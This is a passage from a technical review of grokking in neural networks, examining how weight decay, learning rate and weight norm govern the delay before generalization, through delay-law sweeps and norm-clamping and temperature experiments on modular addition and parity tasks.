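Musat compared the more general prediction with ordinary training in five small ReLU networks that learned addition modulo 11. At each point in training, Musat measured the angle between the networks' movement, averaged over ten steps, and the estimated direction of fastest norm reduction along the zero-loss set. The two directions agreed best while the networks were grokking and less well during the rest of the run, including the plateau, which the drift is supposed to explain.

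These derivations assume gradient flow, but most grokking experiments use AdamW. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) partly extends them to other optimizers. It assumes norm minimization on the zero-loss set and proves that, when gradients are bounded, each step of AdamW, Muon or Lion shrinks the squared norm by a fixed fraction, apart from a limited amount that the loss gradient can add. This bounds the norm but does not determine the direction in which the weights move along the zero-loss set.

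### Brief changes of weight decay

If drift controls how long the plateau lasts, briefly increasing weight decay should make the network generalize sooner, and briefly reducing it should delay generalization. Lin and Wang (2026) tested this in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, using AdamW on modular addition and two parity tasks. They copied a network's full state at many points on the plateau, changed λ for a short period, returned λ to its original value, and recorded when test accuracy passed a threshold. They ran 239,260 such branches from 70 training runs.

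In one run on a parity task, the network fitted its training set at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. Changing the weight decay λ before roughly epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. When the change was made after about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, more decay led to earlier generalization and less decay to later generalization, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this consistent effect appeared. The other tasks showed the same pattern on different timescales.

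Lin and Wang also checked whether the altered networks reached the same kind of solution as the originals. They interpolated linearly between the two networks' weights and looked for a rise in test loss along the path. In the parity run, the rise was large after early changes to λ but close to zero after late ones. Early changes therefore tended to lead the network to a different solution, while late changes mostly affected how long it took to reach the same one. This fits drift along a fixed route in the later part of the plateau, but not a simple countdown that starts as soon as the network has fitted its data.

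Across 30 runs of that parity task, the total weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the fit throughout the plateau. Lin and Wang conclude that a slow fall in the total norm does not explain why the responses became ordered. The total norm is a poor measure of progress in these runs, but drift remains possible, because under the slow equation a network can move by up to a fifth of its norm in one decay time while the norm falls by only 4%.

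### A sharp switch from smooth decay

Slow drift explains a delay more easily than a sudden rise in test accuracy. According to Kim, the decay of unseen weights does not explain the abrupt jump. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that smooth decay can produce a sharp switch when the initial weights are very large.

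Training starts from fixed weights w̄ multiplied by a large number α (no longer the ratio of weights to examples). The network must be smooth and homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^h for some fixed power h. Its initial output is zero on every input, and λ shrinks as a power of 1/α.

In the early phase, the weights stay close to ρw̄, where ρ = αe^(−λt). The norm shrinks as in free decay, but the direction hardly changes. The network can fit its data anyway because large weights amplify small changes. If the weights are ρ(w̄ + δ), the output is approximately

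ρ^h ∇f(w̄; x)·δ,

where f is the network's output and the gradient is with respect to the weights. With h = 2, ρ = 100 and a gradient of length one, an output of 1 requires a δ of only about 1/10,000. The network then behaves as a linear model whose features, ∇f(w̄; x), are fixed at the start. Such a model is a kernel predictor.

As ρ falls, δ has to grow to maintain the fit. Once ρ is near 1, δ is about as large as w̄, the linear approximation fails and the features start to change. This happens at about

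t = (ln α)/λ,

or (ln α)/(ηλ) steps, which is the delay law of the linear models with α as the ratio of norms.

For squared loss, Lyu and colleagues prove that, for any small fraction c, the predictions at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ converge to those of the smallest-norm linear model with the initial features as α goes to infinity. They also prove that, in the same limit, at some time between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, the weights come arbitrarily close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm among all weights that fit the data. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a minimum. When time is measured in units of (ln α)/λ, the switch takes place in an arbitrarily narrow window around 1.

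A diagonal linear network shows how this can happen while the norm falls smoothly. In the version that Lyu and colleagues use, the output is a sum of terms (a² − b²)x, one for each input x, and every a and b starts at α. The loss gradient multiplies a and b by opposite factors, so it cancels from their product, which falls exactly as

m = α²e^(−2λt).

The effective weight a² − b² equals 2m·sinh(2z), where z is the input's accumulated gradient signal. The weight is proportional to the signal when m is large, as in a linear model, but grows exponentially with it when m is small, so the weight starts to concentrate on a few inputs. At m = 0.001, if one input has an effective weight of 1, another with two thirds of its signal has a weight of only 0.1.

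For effective weights near 1, most of this change happens as m falls from 10 to 0.1, which takes 2.3/λ regardless of α. The wait until the midpoint of the change is (ln α)/λ, which is 2.3/λ for α = 10 and 23/λ for α = 10¹⁰. As α grows, the change becomes sharper relative to the wait, though it takes just as long. Gradient flow never increases the regularized loss, so the change crosses no barrier. A narrow transition can therefore follow a long plateau without a metastable state.

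Lyu and colleagues tested the regression theory on a 97 × 97 multiplication table with entries scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They revealed 5% of the entries and used α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The early predictor fills every unobserved entry with zero, except those that mirror an observed one. Training loss reached its minimum in about ten steps, but test loss fell sharply only after about a million. The formula (ln α)/(ηλ) gives 230,000 steps, which is too low by a factor of about four. An error of this size is reasonable because the theorem holds in the limit of infinite α, and α was only 10 here.

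A two-layer ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97 fitted the training set within a million steps, but its test accuracy jumped only after roughly ten million, about twice 1/(ηλ). Starting with larger weights delayed the jump, as the theory predicts, although ReLU again violates its smoothness assumption.

### Why classification is harder

Modular addition is usually treated as a classification task with cross-entropy loss, and the theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not apply to it. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can typically reduce the loss further by enlarging its weights. Without weight decay, the weights then grow without limit, so the first phase does not end at a finite point and the zero-loss set is effectively at infinity.

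Weight decay stops the growth at a point that depends on λ. For a single weight with loss e^(−w) and penalty (λ/2)w², the minimum satisfies e^(−w) = λw, so w is about 7.2 for λ = 0.0001 and 11.4 for λ = 0.000001. As λ goes to zero, the surface along which the network is supposed to drift keeps moving outward.

Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the direction of the weights instead of their position. The relevant quantity is the margin, the smallest amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the alternative's, relative to the size of the weights. Their proof covers two-class classification with an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the examples are well classified. Just before time (ln α)/λ, the network matches the maximum-margin classifier that uses the initial features. Soon afterwards, the direction of its weights comes close to satisfying the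 first-order conditions for maximizing the full network's margin. In their experiments, the late improvement was far slower and no longer sharp without weight decay.

The result still does not cover a transformer trained with AdamW. It guarantees only that the weights approach the required direction at some time within the window, so it gives little information about what happens after the switch. Boursier and colleagues also characterize the long-run limit, but for bounded problems.

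### When the low-norm solution generalizes worse

Multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous classifier by the same positive number leaves its answers unchanged. Lyu and colleagues point out that the same classifiers are therefore available at every norm, so a smaller norm cannot by itself improve the answers. Weight decay improves generalization only if it also changes the direction of the weight vector in a way that produces a better function.

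Whether the new function is better depends on the data. In the diagonal network, the early classifier maximizes the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the effective weights. If the first-order conditions lead to the true optimum, the late classifier maximizes the margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions that use few inputs.

Lyu and colleagues first chose a task that suits the late classifier. Each example had 100,000 inputs of +1 or −1, only three of which determined the answer. Standard bounds suggest that the early classifier needs on the order of 300,000 examples and the late one on the order of 100. With 256 examples, the network quickly fitted the training set but generalized poorly at first. Its test accuracy later rose sharply to 100%.

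They then trained the network on data that favored the early classifier. The new examples came from a Gaussian distribution split into two classes by a wide gap, along a direction that generally involves many inputs. With 32 training examples, the early classifier reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets. Continued training with weight decay then reduced test accuracy to nearly 50%, which is chance level. Lyu and colleagues call this *misgrokking*. As in the successful run, weight decay moves the network toward a solution with smaller weights, but here that solution generalizes poorly.

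For some tasks, low norm provably leads to good generalization. Lyu and colleagues show this for matrix completion. If the true matrix has low rank, its structure is spread evenly enough across the entries, and the training data include enough of them, gradient flow with weight decay eventually recovers the whole matrix, with an error that goes to zero as λ does. The norm explanation of grokking therefore depends on the assumption, for each task, that the low-norm solution reached in training generalizes. Musat's simulation supports this assumption for modular addition with squared loss, since reducing the norm was enough to produce the circular representation.

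## Parameter sweeps: does the delay scale as predicted?

If weight decay sets the length of the plateau, doubling either λ or η should halve the delay. Experimenters can test this by training many networks that differ in only one of these settings. On a log-log plot of delay against λ, a delay proportional to 1/λ follows a straight line whose slope, −1, is the exponent of λ. An exponent of −0.5 would mean that λ has to rise fourfold to halve the delay.

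### The norm-separation delay law

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong and colleagues tested a formula that also includes the weight norm:

delay = (c/(ηλ)) ln(‖w₁‖²/‖w₂‖²).

Here w₁ is the weight vector when the network first fits its training set, w₂ is the weight vector after grokking, and c is a constant. Free decay would give c = ½. The group's transformers were far narrower than the proof requires, so the evidence for the formula in these networks comes from the 293 training runs.

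In their standard run, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and B = 512. They varied λ, with ten runs at each value. They calculated an adjusted delay, which is the delay times λ, divided by the logarithm in the formula. If the formula is right, the adjusted delay should be the same at every λ.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to grokking | Squared norm at the fit | Squared norm at the end | Adjusted delay |
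|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 434 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – |

Raising λ tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, shortened the time to grokking only sixfold, an exponent of about −0.8. But these times are measured from the start of training. The delays after the initial fit, calculated from the adjusted figures, were roughly 12,100, 4,200, 2,100 and 1,000 steps, a twelvefold fall with an exponent of about −1.1. The total time fell by less because stronger decay also slowed the initial fit, from about 600 steps to about 1,100.

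A plain 1/λ law seems to predict the delays better than the full formula, although Truong and colleagues argue the opposite and attribute the departure from 1/λ to the norms. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the observed delay fell by a factor of twelve. The plain law predicts a factor of ten, while the full formula predicts 8.5 because the logarithm of the norm ratio rises from 1.94 to 2.28. The adjusted delay fell by 30%, from 625 to 434, while the delay multiplied by λ alone stayed between about 990 and 1,260. The full formula does get the overall scale right, since the adjusted delays correspond to values of c between 0.43 and 0.63.

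The norm ratio also predicted too little variation when the task changed. Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, a factor of 3.6, while the logarithm of the norm ratio fell by a factor of only 1.7. Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the predicted and measured delays, but that can be high even when the predictions vary much less than the measurements. Multiplication modulo 97 took 3.5 times as long to grok as addition, although the logarithms of their norm ratios, 3.2 and 2.6, differ by a factor of only 1.2.

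They also used the formula to forecast the delay soon after the fit, by extrapolating the early fall of the norm. Across 60 runs at the standard settings, the forecast had an average error of 34.6% and overestimated the delay in 57 runs. The delays had a standard deviation of about 19% of their mean, so guessing the average delay every time would have given an average error of only about 15%.

### Too little and too much decay

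None of the runs at λ = 0.01 grokked within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues treat this as a separate regime, in which there is no difference in norm to drive the transition. However, the 1/λ law predicts a delay of about 120,000 steps at this setting, so the runs may have been too short. Their final norm was measured when training stopped, so it is little evidence of the value the norm would have reached with longer training.

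The same problem affects an independent study. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, using the whole training set at each step. One of their sweeps used a four-layer feedforward network and gradient descent with momentum, at η = 0.03 and μ = 0.9. Three runs at each λ gave these results:

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
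|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – |

From λ = 0.0001 to 0.001, the delay fell by a factor of 8.7, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.94. Extending the 1/λ law to weaker decay gives a delay of about 440,000 steps at λ = 0.00005 and 2.2 million at 0.00001. Training stopped at 400,000 steps, so the law roughly predicts the failures at weak decay. Manir and Rupa's averages are also biased, because they leave out the runs that did not finish, which have the longest delays.

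Runs with strong decay failed for a different reason. At λ = 0.002, only twice the best value, the networks could not fit the training set within 60,000 steps, so there was no delay to measure. The three late successes at λ = 2 in the transformer sweep are harder to interpret. The squared norm was about 600 both at the fit and at the end, so the formula predicts no delay, yet grokking took more than 40,000 steps. Truong and colleagues give only the total time for these runs, so it is unclear whether the networks were slow to fit the training set or slow to generalize afterwards.

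The upper limit on λ also depends on the optimizer. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, plain gradient descent failed in all five runs where AdamW succeeded. Weight decay drove the squared norm below 0.0001 before the network had learned anything. AdamW can withstand such strong decay because it rescales small gradients. Truong and colleagues conclude that grokking needs an optimizer that can memorize the data despite the decay. Manir and Rupa found that gradient descent with momentum meets that condition if λ is small enough. In their three-run comparisons, the best λ was 0.001 for the feedforward network trained with momentum and 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW.

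### The learning rate

The learning rate should affect the delay in the same way as λ. Truong and colleagues lowered η from 0.002 to 0.0001 at λ = 1, and the average time to grokking rose from 840 steps to about 100,000. A twentyfold decrease in η therefore increased the time 119-fold, which gives an exponent of −1.6 instead of the predicted −1.

They nevertheless count this sweep as a confirmation, because a straight line fitted to the grokking times against 1/η explains 92% of their variation. But the line's intercept is −10,689 steps, and it would be near zero if the times were proportional to 1/η. At the highest learning rate, the line predicts grokking more than 5,000 steps before training starts. In another grid of runs that varied both η and λ, the time multiplied by ηλ should have been nearly constant, but its standard deviation was 2.7 times its mean.

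A later sweep by the same group came much closer to the prediction. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered the same range of η with a similar transformer. The median time to grokking rose from 1,700 steps to 35,600 as η fell, a factor of 21, or an exponent of almost exactly −1. In the λ sweep, the median fell from 45,550 steps at λ = 0.097 to 1,400 at λ = 2, an exponent of −1.15. All three runs at λ = 2 grokked, whereas most of the runs at that value in the earlier sweep had failed to. The later study used the whole training set at each step instead of batches of 512, and trained on 40% of the table instead of half. Either change could have affected the results, and their effects can't be separated by comparing the two sweeps.

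### The first-passage law

Truong and colleagues used these runs to test whether measurements at one setting could predict delays at others. They treat grokking as the moment when the falling squared norm first passes a threshold V:

delay ≈ ln(‖w₁‖²/V) / (2κηλ).

The factor κ corrects for the difference between AdamW and free decay. Calibration runs at η = 0.001, λ = 1 and p = 97 gave κ = 0.252 and V = 2,501, the median squared norm when test accuracy reached 50%. With both constants fixed at these values, the law predicted the delay in 26 runs with other values of η and λ. The delays spanned a factor of 41, and the mean error was 17.7%. Repeated runs at the calibration setting differed by about 20%, so the error could hardly have been much smaller.

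Most of this success comes from the factor 1/(ηλ). A rough calculation from the published medians suggests that scaling the calibration delay by 1/(ηλ), with no norm term, would give an average error of 20–25%. The norm term therefore adds only a little accuracy. The law requires the weight norm at the point when each new run fits the training data, so it cannot predict a delay before training starts.

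It transferred less well to other moduli. The error rose to 23.3% over all 46 held-out runs, which included feedforward networks and four other moduli. It reached 46% at p = 67 and 70% at p = 53. The squared norm at which test accuracy passed 50% was about 1,200 at p = 53 and 3,300 at p = 113, so a single threshold could not fit both. The ratio of that value to the squared norm at the fit varied less, and was around 0.2 in the one-layer transformers.

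The group's two papers seem to disagree about AdamW. According to the first, the squared norm shrinks 41% faster than ηλ; according to the second, it shrinks about four times more slowly than 2ηλ. Free decay of a squared norm has a rate of 2ηλ, so the first measurement is really 30% slower than free decay. Much of the remaining difference comes from the curves used to fit the data. AdamW keeps taking steps of roughly η in each weight even when the gradients are small. If these steps are random, they add about η²m per step to the squared norm of m weights, while decay removes 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance when

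‖w‖² = ηm/(2λ).

The first study fitted curves that level off at such a floor. The second fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the norm, which understates the rate as the norm nears its floor. When Truong and colleagues allowed for a floor, the estimated rate for the one-layer transformer rose to 55% of the free rate. Raising either η or λ speeds up the decay, but raising η lifts the floor and raising λ lowers it, so the two are not interchangeable.

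### Norm and direction

A smaller norm cannot by itself improve a homogeneous classifier's answers, so Truong and colleagues also tracked the angle between the current weights and the weights when the network fit the training data. All 36 networks they trained, across 12 settings, grokked. When test accuracy reached 50%, the angle averaged 53°. The average was largest for the smallest modulus, at 73° for p = 53, and fell to 44° for p = 113.

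They derive a minimum angle by asking how far the weights must turn to correct enough wrong test answers. If M is the gap in scores that the network has to overcome and G is the largest gradient of a score with respect to the weights, then, leaving out error terms, the angle must satisfy

sin(angle) ≥ M/(2G‖w₁‖).

Truong and colleagues report that the theorem gives a minimum angle of 47°, close to the 47.8° they measured at p = 97. But their estimates, M = 800, G = 11 and ‖w₁‖ = 109, give only 19.5°. Dropping the factor of two and rounding G to 10 gives the reported value. A larger problem is that the worst-case error from treating the network as linear is about 1,450. This exceeds M, so the theorem guarantees no minimum angle for these networks.

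Across five moduli, the product of the sine of the measured angle and the norm at the fit stayed between 81.5 and 85.4. Truong and colleagues used the product's value at p = 89 to predict the angle at p = 97 to within one degree.

The norm approached its final value about four times faster than the angle did. Truong and colleagues say in one appendix that the fall in norm is the slower process that limits the speed of grokking, and in another that the change of direction limits it. The time constants support the second claim. A formula based on the norm can still predict the delay, because the ratio between the two time constants stayed fairly steady as η and λ changed. For the same reason, these sweeps cannot show which process limits the speed of grokking.

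### Two independent tests

Kim ran a sweep under conditions closer to those of the exact theory, using squared loss, full-batch training, and momentum with coupled weight decay. The network had two layers and learned addition modulo 17 from 158 of the 289 pairs. Kim started it with weights five times the usual size so that it would memorize first. In the main run, it fitted the training set at about step 400 and reached 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500.

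The sweep combined three values each of η, λ and μ, giving 27 settings over which the predicted timescale (1 − μ)/(ηλ) varied by a factor of 60. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy within the time allowed, the time to reach it scaled as this quantity to the power 1.01, almost exactly the predicted value of 1. This is the only one of these sweeps that tests the momentum factor. However, every setting used the same random initialization and training pairs, so the sweep does not show how much the times depend on either. The separate effects of η, λ and μ could also differ from the prediction in ways that partly cancel when a single exponent is fitted to the combined quantity.

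The transformer results of Manir and Rupa are much noisier. With AdamW and three runs per setting, the mean delay was about 203,000 steps at λ = 0.1, 35,000 at 0.5, 44,000 at 1, 65,000 at 2 and 24,000 at 5. A fiftyfold increase in λ shortened the delay about eightfold. When they repeated the λ = 5 setting with five runs, the mean rose to 50,800. These data fit the claim that more weight decay usually shortens the delay, but they are too scattered to support any particular exponent.

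Manir and Rupa also found a large difference in delay that ηλ cannot explain. They trained feedforward networks with ReLU and GELU activations at the same η, λ and μ. Over five runs each, the mean delay was 196,800 steps with ReLU and 45,600 with GELU. In single runs that recorded the norm, both networks started at a root-mean-square weight of 0.209 and grokked at almost the same value, 0.0219 for ReLU and 0.0236 for GELU. With coupled decay and no loss gradient, the weights would shrink this much in only about 15,000 steps. The loss gradient must therefore have slowed the shrinkage in both networks, and far more in the ReLU network. Norm drift allows for this, but the constant in the 1/(ηλ) formula must then differ between networks, and nobody has derived it.

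### When the destination moves

The simple 1/λ prediction assumes that λ changes only the speed of the drift, but λ also changes where the drift begins and ends. In the first transformer sweep, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the squared norm at the fit by a factor of five and the final squared norm by a factor of seven. These changes nearly cancelled in the ratio of the two squared norms, which helps explain why the delay stayed nearly proportional to 1/λ, but the theory does not imply that they will cancel in other networks.

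In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues measured how the norm at grokking depends on each setting in a small feedforward network. This norm fell from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3. It stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 when they trained on between 30% and 65% of the table modulo 59. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate η changed the time to grokking sevenfold but the norm at grokking by less than 1%. Varying η is therefore a cleaner test of the drift speed than varying λ, at least in this network. The time to grokking scaled with η with an exponent of about −0.85, compared with −1.6 and −1 in the group's transformer sweeps.

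Manir and Rupa interpret a similar clustering as evidence for a threshold norm set mainly by the network's width. Their five networks of width 512 grokked at an average root-mean-square weight of 0.0219, but the two transformers among them differed by a factor of 1.6, with the lower value at the higher λ. The norm at grokking could also be consistent without causing grokking. Test accuracy rises quickly while the norm changes slowly, so repeated runs that grok at similar times will have similar norms either way. Only interventions that hold the norm fixed can test directly whether it causes grokking.

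The delay law has another weakness as a prediction, because it uses the norm after grokking, which is known only once grokking has happened. An example is sparse parity, a task in which the network has to tell whether an odd or even number of a few chosen bits are 1 and ignore the other bits. In the first study, Truong and colleagues trained 15 feedforward networks on this task. All of them learned the training and test examples at about the same time, and their squared norms ended 1.6 to 2 times higher than when they fit the training examples. Truong and colleagues count this as a correct prediction that a task without a fall in norm will show no delay.

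Three months later, Truong and colleagues reported grokking on sparse parity, at a norm that depended on λ but not on η. Both results can be right, since a network with plenty of data may never need to memorize it, and Lin and Wang also saw long plateaus on parity tasks. But if both are right, the first study found no delay because of its particular set-up rather than the task, and no one could have used the delay law to predict which set-ups would grok.

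## Interventions: holding, freezing or rescaling the norm

The weight norm falls before many networks generalize. The smaller weights might cause the generalization, or the network might build the generalizing solution first, with weight decay then removing weights that are no longer needed. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the norm and leave everything else alone. This is hard because the norm also affects the size of the network's outputs and how far each training step turns the weight vector.

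In the ordinary feedforward runs of *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the norm at grokking depended on λ but hardly on the amount of training data. Truong and colleagues also found that this norm changed by less than 2% when they raised the accuracy threshold from 80% to 95%, and rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus went from 29 to 97. So for a given task and λ, the network seems able to generalize only once its norm reaches a threshold.

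### Holding the norm at a chosen value

To test for a threshold, Truong and colleagues clamped the norm. They let each network fit its training data, and then after every training step multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor that returned the norm to a chosen value. They set this value as a multiple of the usual norm at grokking, 54.6. Each clamped network started from the same weights and training pairs as an unclamped one. With λ = 1, 40% of the addition table modulo 59 and 16 runs per setting, the median times to grokking were:

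| Multiple of the usual norm | Norm | Steps at η = 0.001 | Steps at η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm the clamp imposed, so 54.6 is not a threshold. A few runs at the highest norm and η = 0.001 had not grokked by the 30,000-step limit, but every run at that norm grokked when the limit was 160,000. At η = 0.001, no run at that norm grokked before step 20,000. The group's earlier work, which had a 20,000-step limit, had concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

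In a finer sweep, the time grew roughly as exp(7.64 × multiple) for multiples between 0.85 and 1.25, so each increase of 0.1 in the multiple slightly more than doubled it. At 1.30, the measured time was only about 0.7 times the formula's value.

The flattening may be partly caused by rounding error. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, repeated two of the high-norm settings with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. At a multiple of 1.15, the 32-bit and 64-bit results agreed. At 1.25, the 32-bit networks grokked after about 25,400 steps, while the 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000. In the 32-bit runs, the probability of the correct answer rounded to exactly one for 31% of the training examples, which removes their gradient. The exponential formula predicts about 27,000 steps at this norm, so its accuracy there seems to depend on limited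 precision. It is unclear whether a network at a still higher norm would generalize late or never.

Truong and colleagues found similar exponents for four moduli between 41 and 71, averaging 7.5, and call the relationship a scaling law. Truong's later measurements cover a wider range and, when converted to the same units, give exponents that fall from roughly 8.7 at p = 43 to 6.1 at p = 113. The exponential is a useful summary of these networks, but nobody has derived it, and its exponent is probably not constant.

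### What changes while the norm stays fixed

The clamp also cancels the direct effect of weight decay. An AdamW step turns the weights w into

(1 − ηλ)w − ηu,

where u is Adam's rescaled gradient. The clamp then resets the length of this vector, so only its direction matters, and the direction is the same as that of

w − (η/(1 − ηλ))u.

Weight decay therefore acts only as a slight increase in the learning rate, of 0.1% at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. When a step lengthens the weight vector, the clamp scales every weight down, so old weights can still fade as new ones grow, but λ no longer sets how fast they fade.

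When the norm is held constant, the network can generalize only by changing the direction of its weight vector. The slow part of grokking must then be a change in direction, such as the formation of the circular representation of numbers, and the norm affects how fast it happens. In the unclamped runs, Truong and colleagues saw the number representations concentrate on a few frequencies while the norm was falling. They did not intervene on the representations, so this part of their evidence shows only that the two changes happened at the same time.

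The learning rate also affected the clamped networks less than the 1/(ηλ) law would suggest, but that law describes how long an unclamped norm takes to fall. Raising η eightfold shortened the grokking time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

The total norm does not fully explain the time to grokking either. When Truong kept it constant but moved some of it between the layer that represents the input numbers and the output layer, the time to grokking changed by a factor of up to 2.2 at p = 59. However, the change in the input layer may also have affected what the network could represent.

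### Rescaling once and freezing the norm

Rescaling the norm once changes the time to grokking much less than clamping it does. When Truong and colleagues set the norm once to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value at grokking and then continued training, the median time stayed within about 15% of the median for untouched networks. The optimizer soon returned the norm to its usual path. When the norm was instead clamped at values across a narrower range, from 0.90 to 1.15 times the usual value, the time varied sevenfold.

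*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, an earlier paper by the same group, found the same thing in a transformer. Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.9 as soon as the network fitted its training data. Their delay law predicts that this would bring grokking forward by about 420 steps. In three runs, grokking came a median of 80 steps later, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. The prediction falls just outside that interval, although three runs are too few to rule it out firmly. Uniform rescaling does not change the direction of the weights, which would explain why it does not save the time needed for that change.

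In the same study, Truong and colleagues froze the norm at its value when the network fitted the data. None of the three frozen runs grokked within 30,000 steps, while all three ordinary runs grokked within about 4,000. The weight vector had turned by only 13° at the end of the frozen runs, compared with about 47° at grokking in the ordinary runs. In three further runs, they switched weight decay off when the network fitted the data and let the norm move freely. These runs also failed to grok, and the final angle was 10°.

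The study that froze the norm concludes that the norm must fall for grokking to occur. The clamp results contradict this as a general claim, but the two experiments are compatible because they held the norm at very different values. The frozen norm was about 109, more than twice the value of about 48 at which the successful runs grokked. The clamp study held the norm at most 30% above its usual value, and grokking there already took nearly seven times as long. A network frozen at 109 could easily need far more than 30,000 steps.

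Freezing the norm removes the effect of decoupled decay, just as switching off decay does, because resetting the norm after each step cancels the decay. Truong and colleagues treat the two tests as mechanistically distinct, but they differ mainly in whether the norm can grow. Together, the tests show that a network left at a high norm without effective decay stays close to its memorizing solution for a long time. The clamp, which imposes lower norms, separates the effect of the norm's value from the effect of its fall, which these two tests do not.

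Resetting the weights thousands of times could disturb training. Truong tested this by copying networks at step 800, after they had fit the training data, and training the copies under different conditions. At p = 59, copies clamped at their current norm took a median of 7,200 further steps to grok, and copies clamped 15% higher took 24,162. Both groups underwent the same resetting, so the difference comes from the clamped norm. Unclamped copies took 4,225 steps, because their norm could fall.

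### The size of the outputs

Even holding the norm exactly fixed does not isolate its effect, because larger weights usually produce larger outputs too. A classifier's raw outputs are scores, one for each possible answer, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Once the correct answer's score is far ahead, its probability is close to one, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on that example shrinks exponentially with the size of the lead. Plain gradient descent then changes the weights very little in response to that example. This is a plausible source of the exponential delay, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Adam compensates for uniformly small gradients.

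Truong separated the norm from the outputs by dividing the scores by a fixed number, called a temperature, before calculating the loss. The temperature is not a weight, so it does not count toward the norm. Raising the clamped norm by 15% lengthened the median time at p = 59 from 3,675 steps to 12,600. With the norm still at the higher value, a temperature of 1.7 brought the time back down to 3,450. The time to fit the training data barely changed, so the temperature shortened the delay without speeding up training in general.

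Setting the temperature to restore the original size of the scores reduces the time to grokking to about 5,200 steps, which removes 83% of the slowdown. For p = 97, it removes 89%. Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, the size of the scores at grokking explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, and adding the norm explained only one or two percentage points more. The temperature experiment is stronger evidence than this correlation because the scores at grokking are themselves a result of training.

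The effect depends on the loss. With squared error, which gives the scores fixed targets, the temperature can hardly change their size. Raising the norm by 15% still lengthened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and Truong leaves the reason open. The explanation also fits a transformer less well. A higher temperature again shortened the delay at a raised norm, from about 16,100 steps to 3,500. But at a temperature of one, networks with the raised norm had smaller scores at grokking than those with the usual norm, yet took 13 times as long to grok. Truong attributes this to the erratic growth of the transformer's scores and gives no percentage for that model.

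### LayerNorm and sparse parity

LayerNorm, a common component of transformers, rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size, so doubling every weight that feeds into it leaves its output unchanged. The total norm therefore includes many weights whose scale has no direct effect on the network's answers.

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm and found that the total norm at grokking varied by about 15–17% with the amount of training data. The norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and so sets the size of the scores, varied by only 3–5%. Clamping any one group of weights had only a weak effect on the time to grokking. Holding the output matrix above its usual norm at most doubled that time.

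Without LayerNorm, clamping the total norm had a larger effect than in the feedforward network. The usual norm at grokking was about 37. The median time to grokking was 718 steps at 0.85 times that value, 6,608 at 1.00, 73,966 at 1.15 and 99,920 at 1.20. The exponent was 15.5, twice that of the feedforward network, and the curve again flattened at the highest norms. The norm therefore controls the speed of grokking most clearly in networks where it also sets the scale of the outputs.

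The clamp experiments support a different conclusion in sparse parity, where only a few input bits matter. Raising or lowering the norm with the clamp gave the same combinations of norm and grokking time as changing the weight decay λ, so a high norm had no effect beyond that of weaker decay. The norm at grokking also depended on the amount of training data, unlike in modular addition.

Truong and colleagues argue that modular addition is different because no setting of λ reproduces the slow, high-norm states that the clamp creates, but their evidence comes from unclamped runs with λ between 1 and 8. At λ = 0.3, their networks grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as under the clamp at 1.15. If grokking time scales as 1/λ, those networks would need about 13,600 steps, close to the 13,426 steps of the clamped ones. The two tasks may be more alike than the comparison suggests, and runs with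 weaker decay would settle the question.

### The effective learning rate

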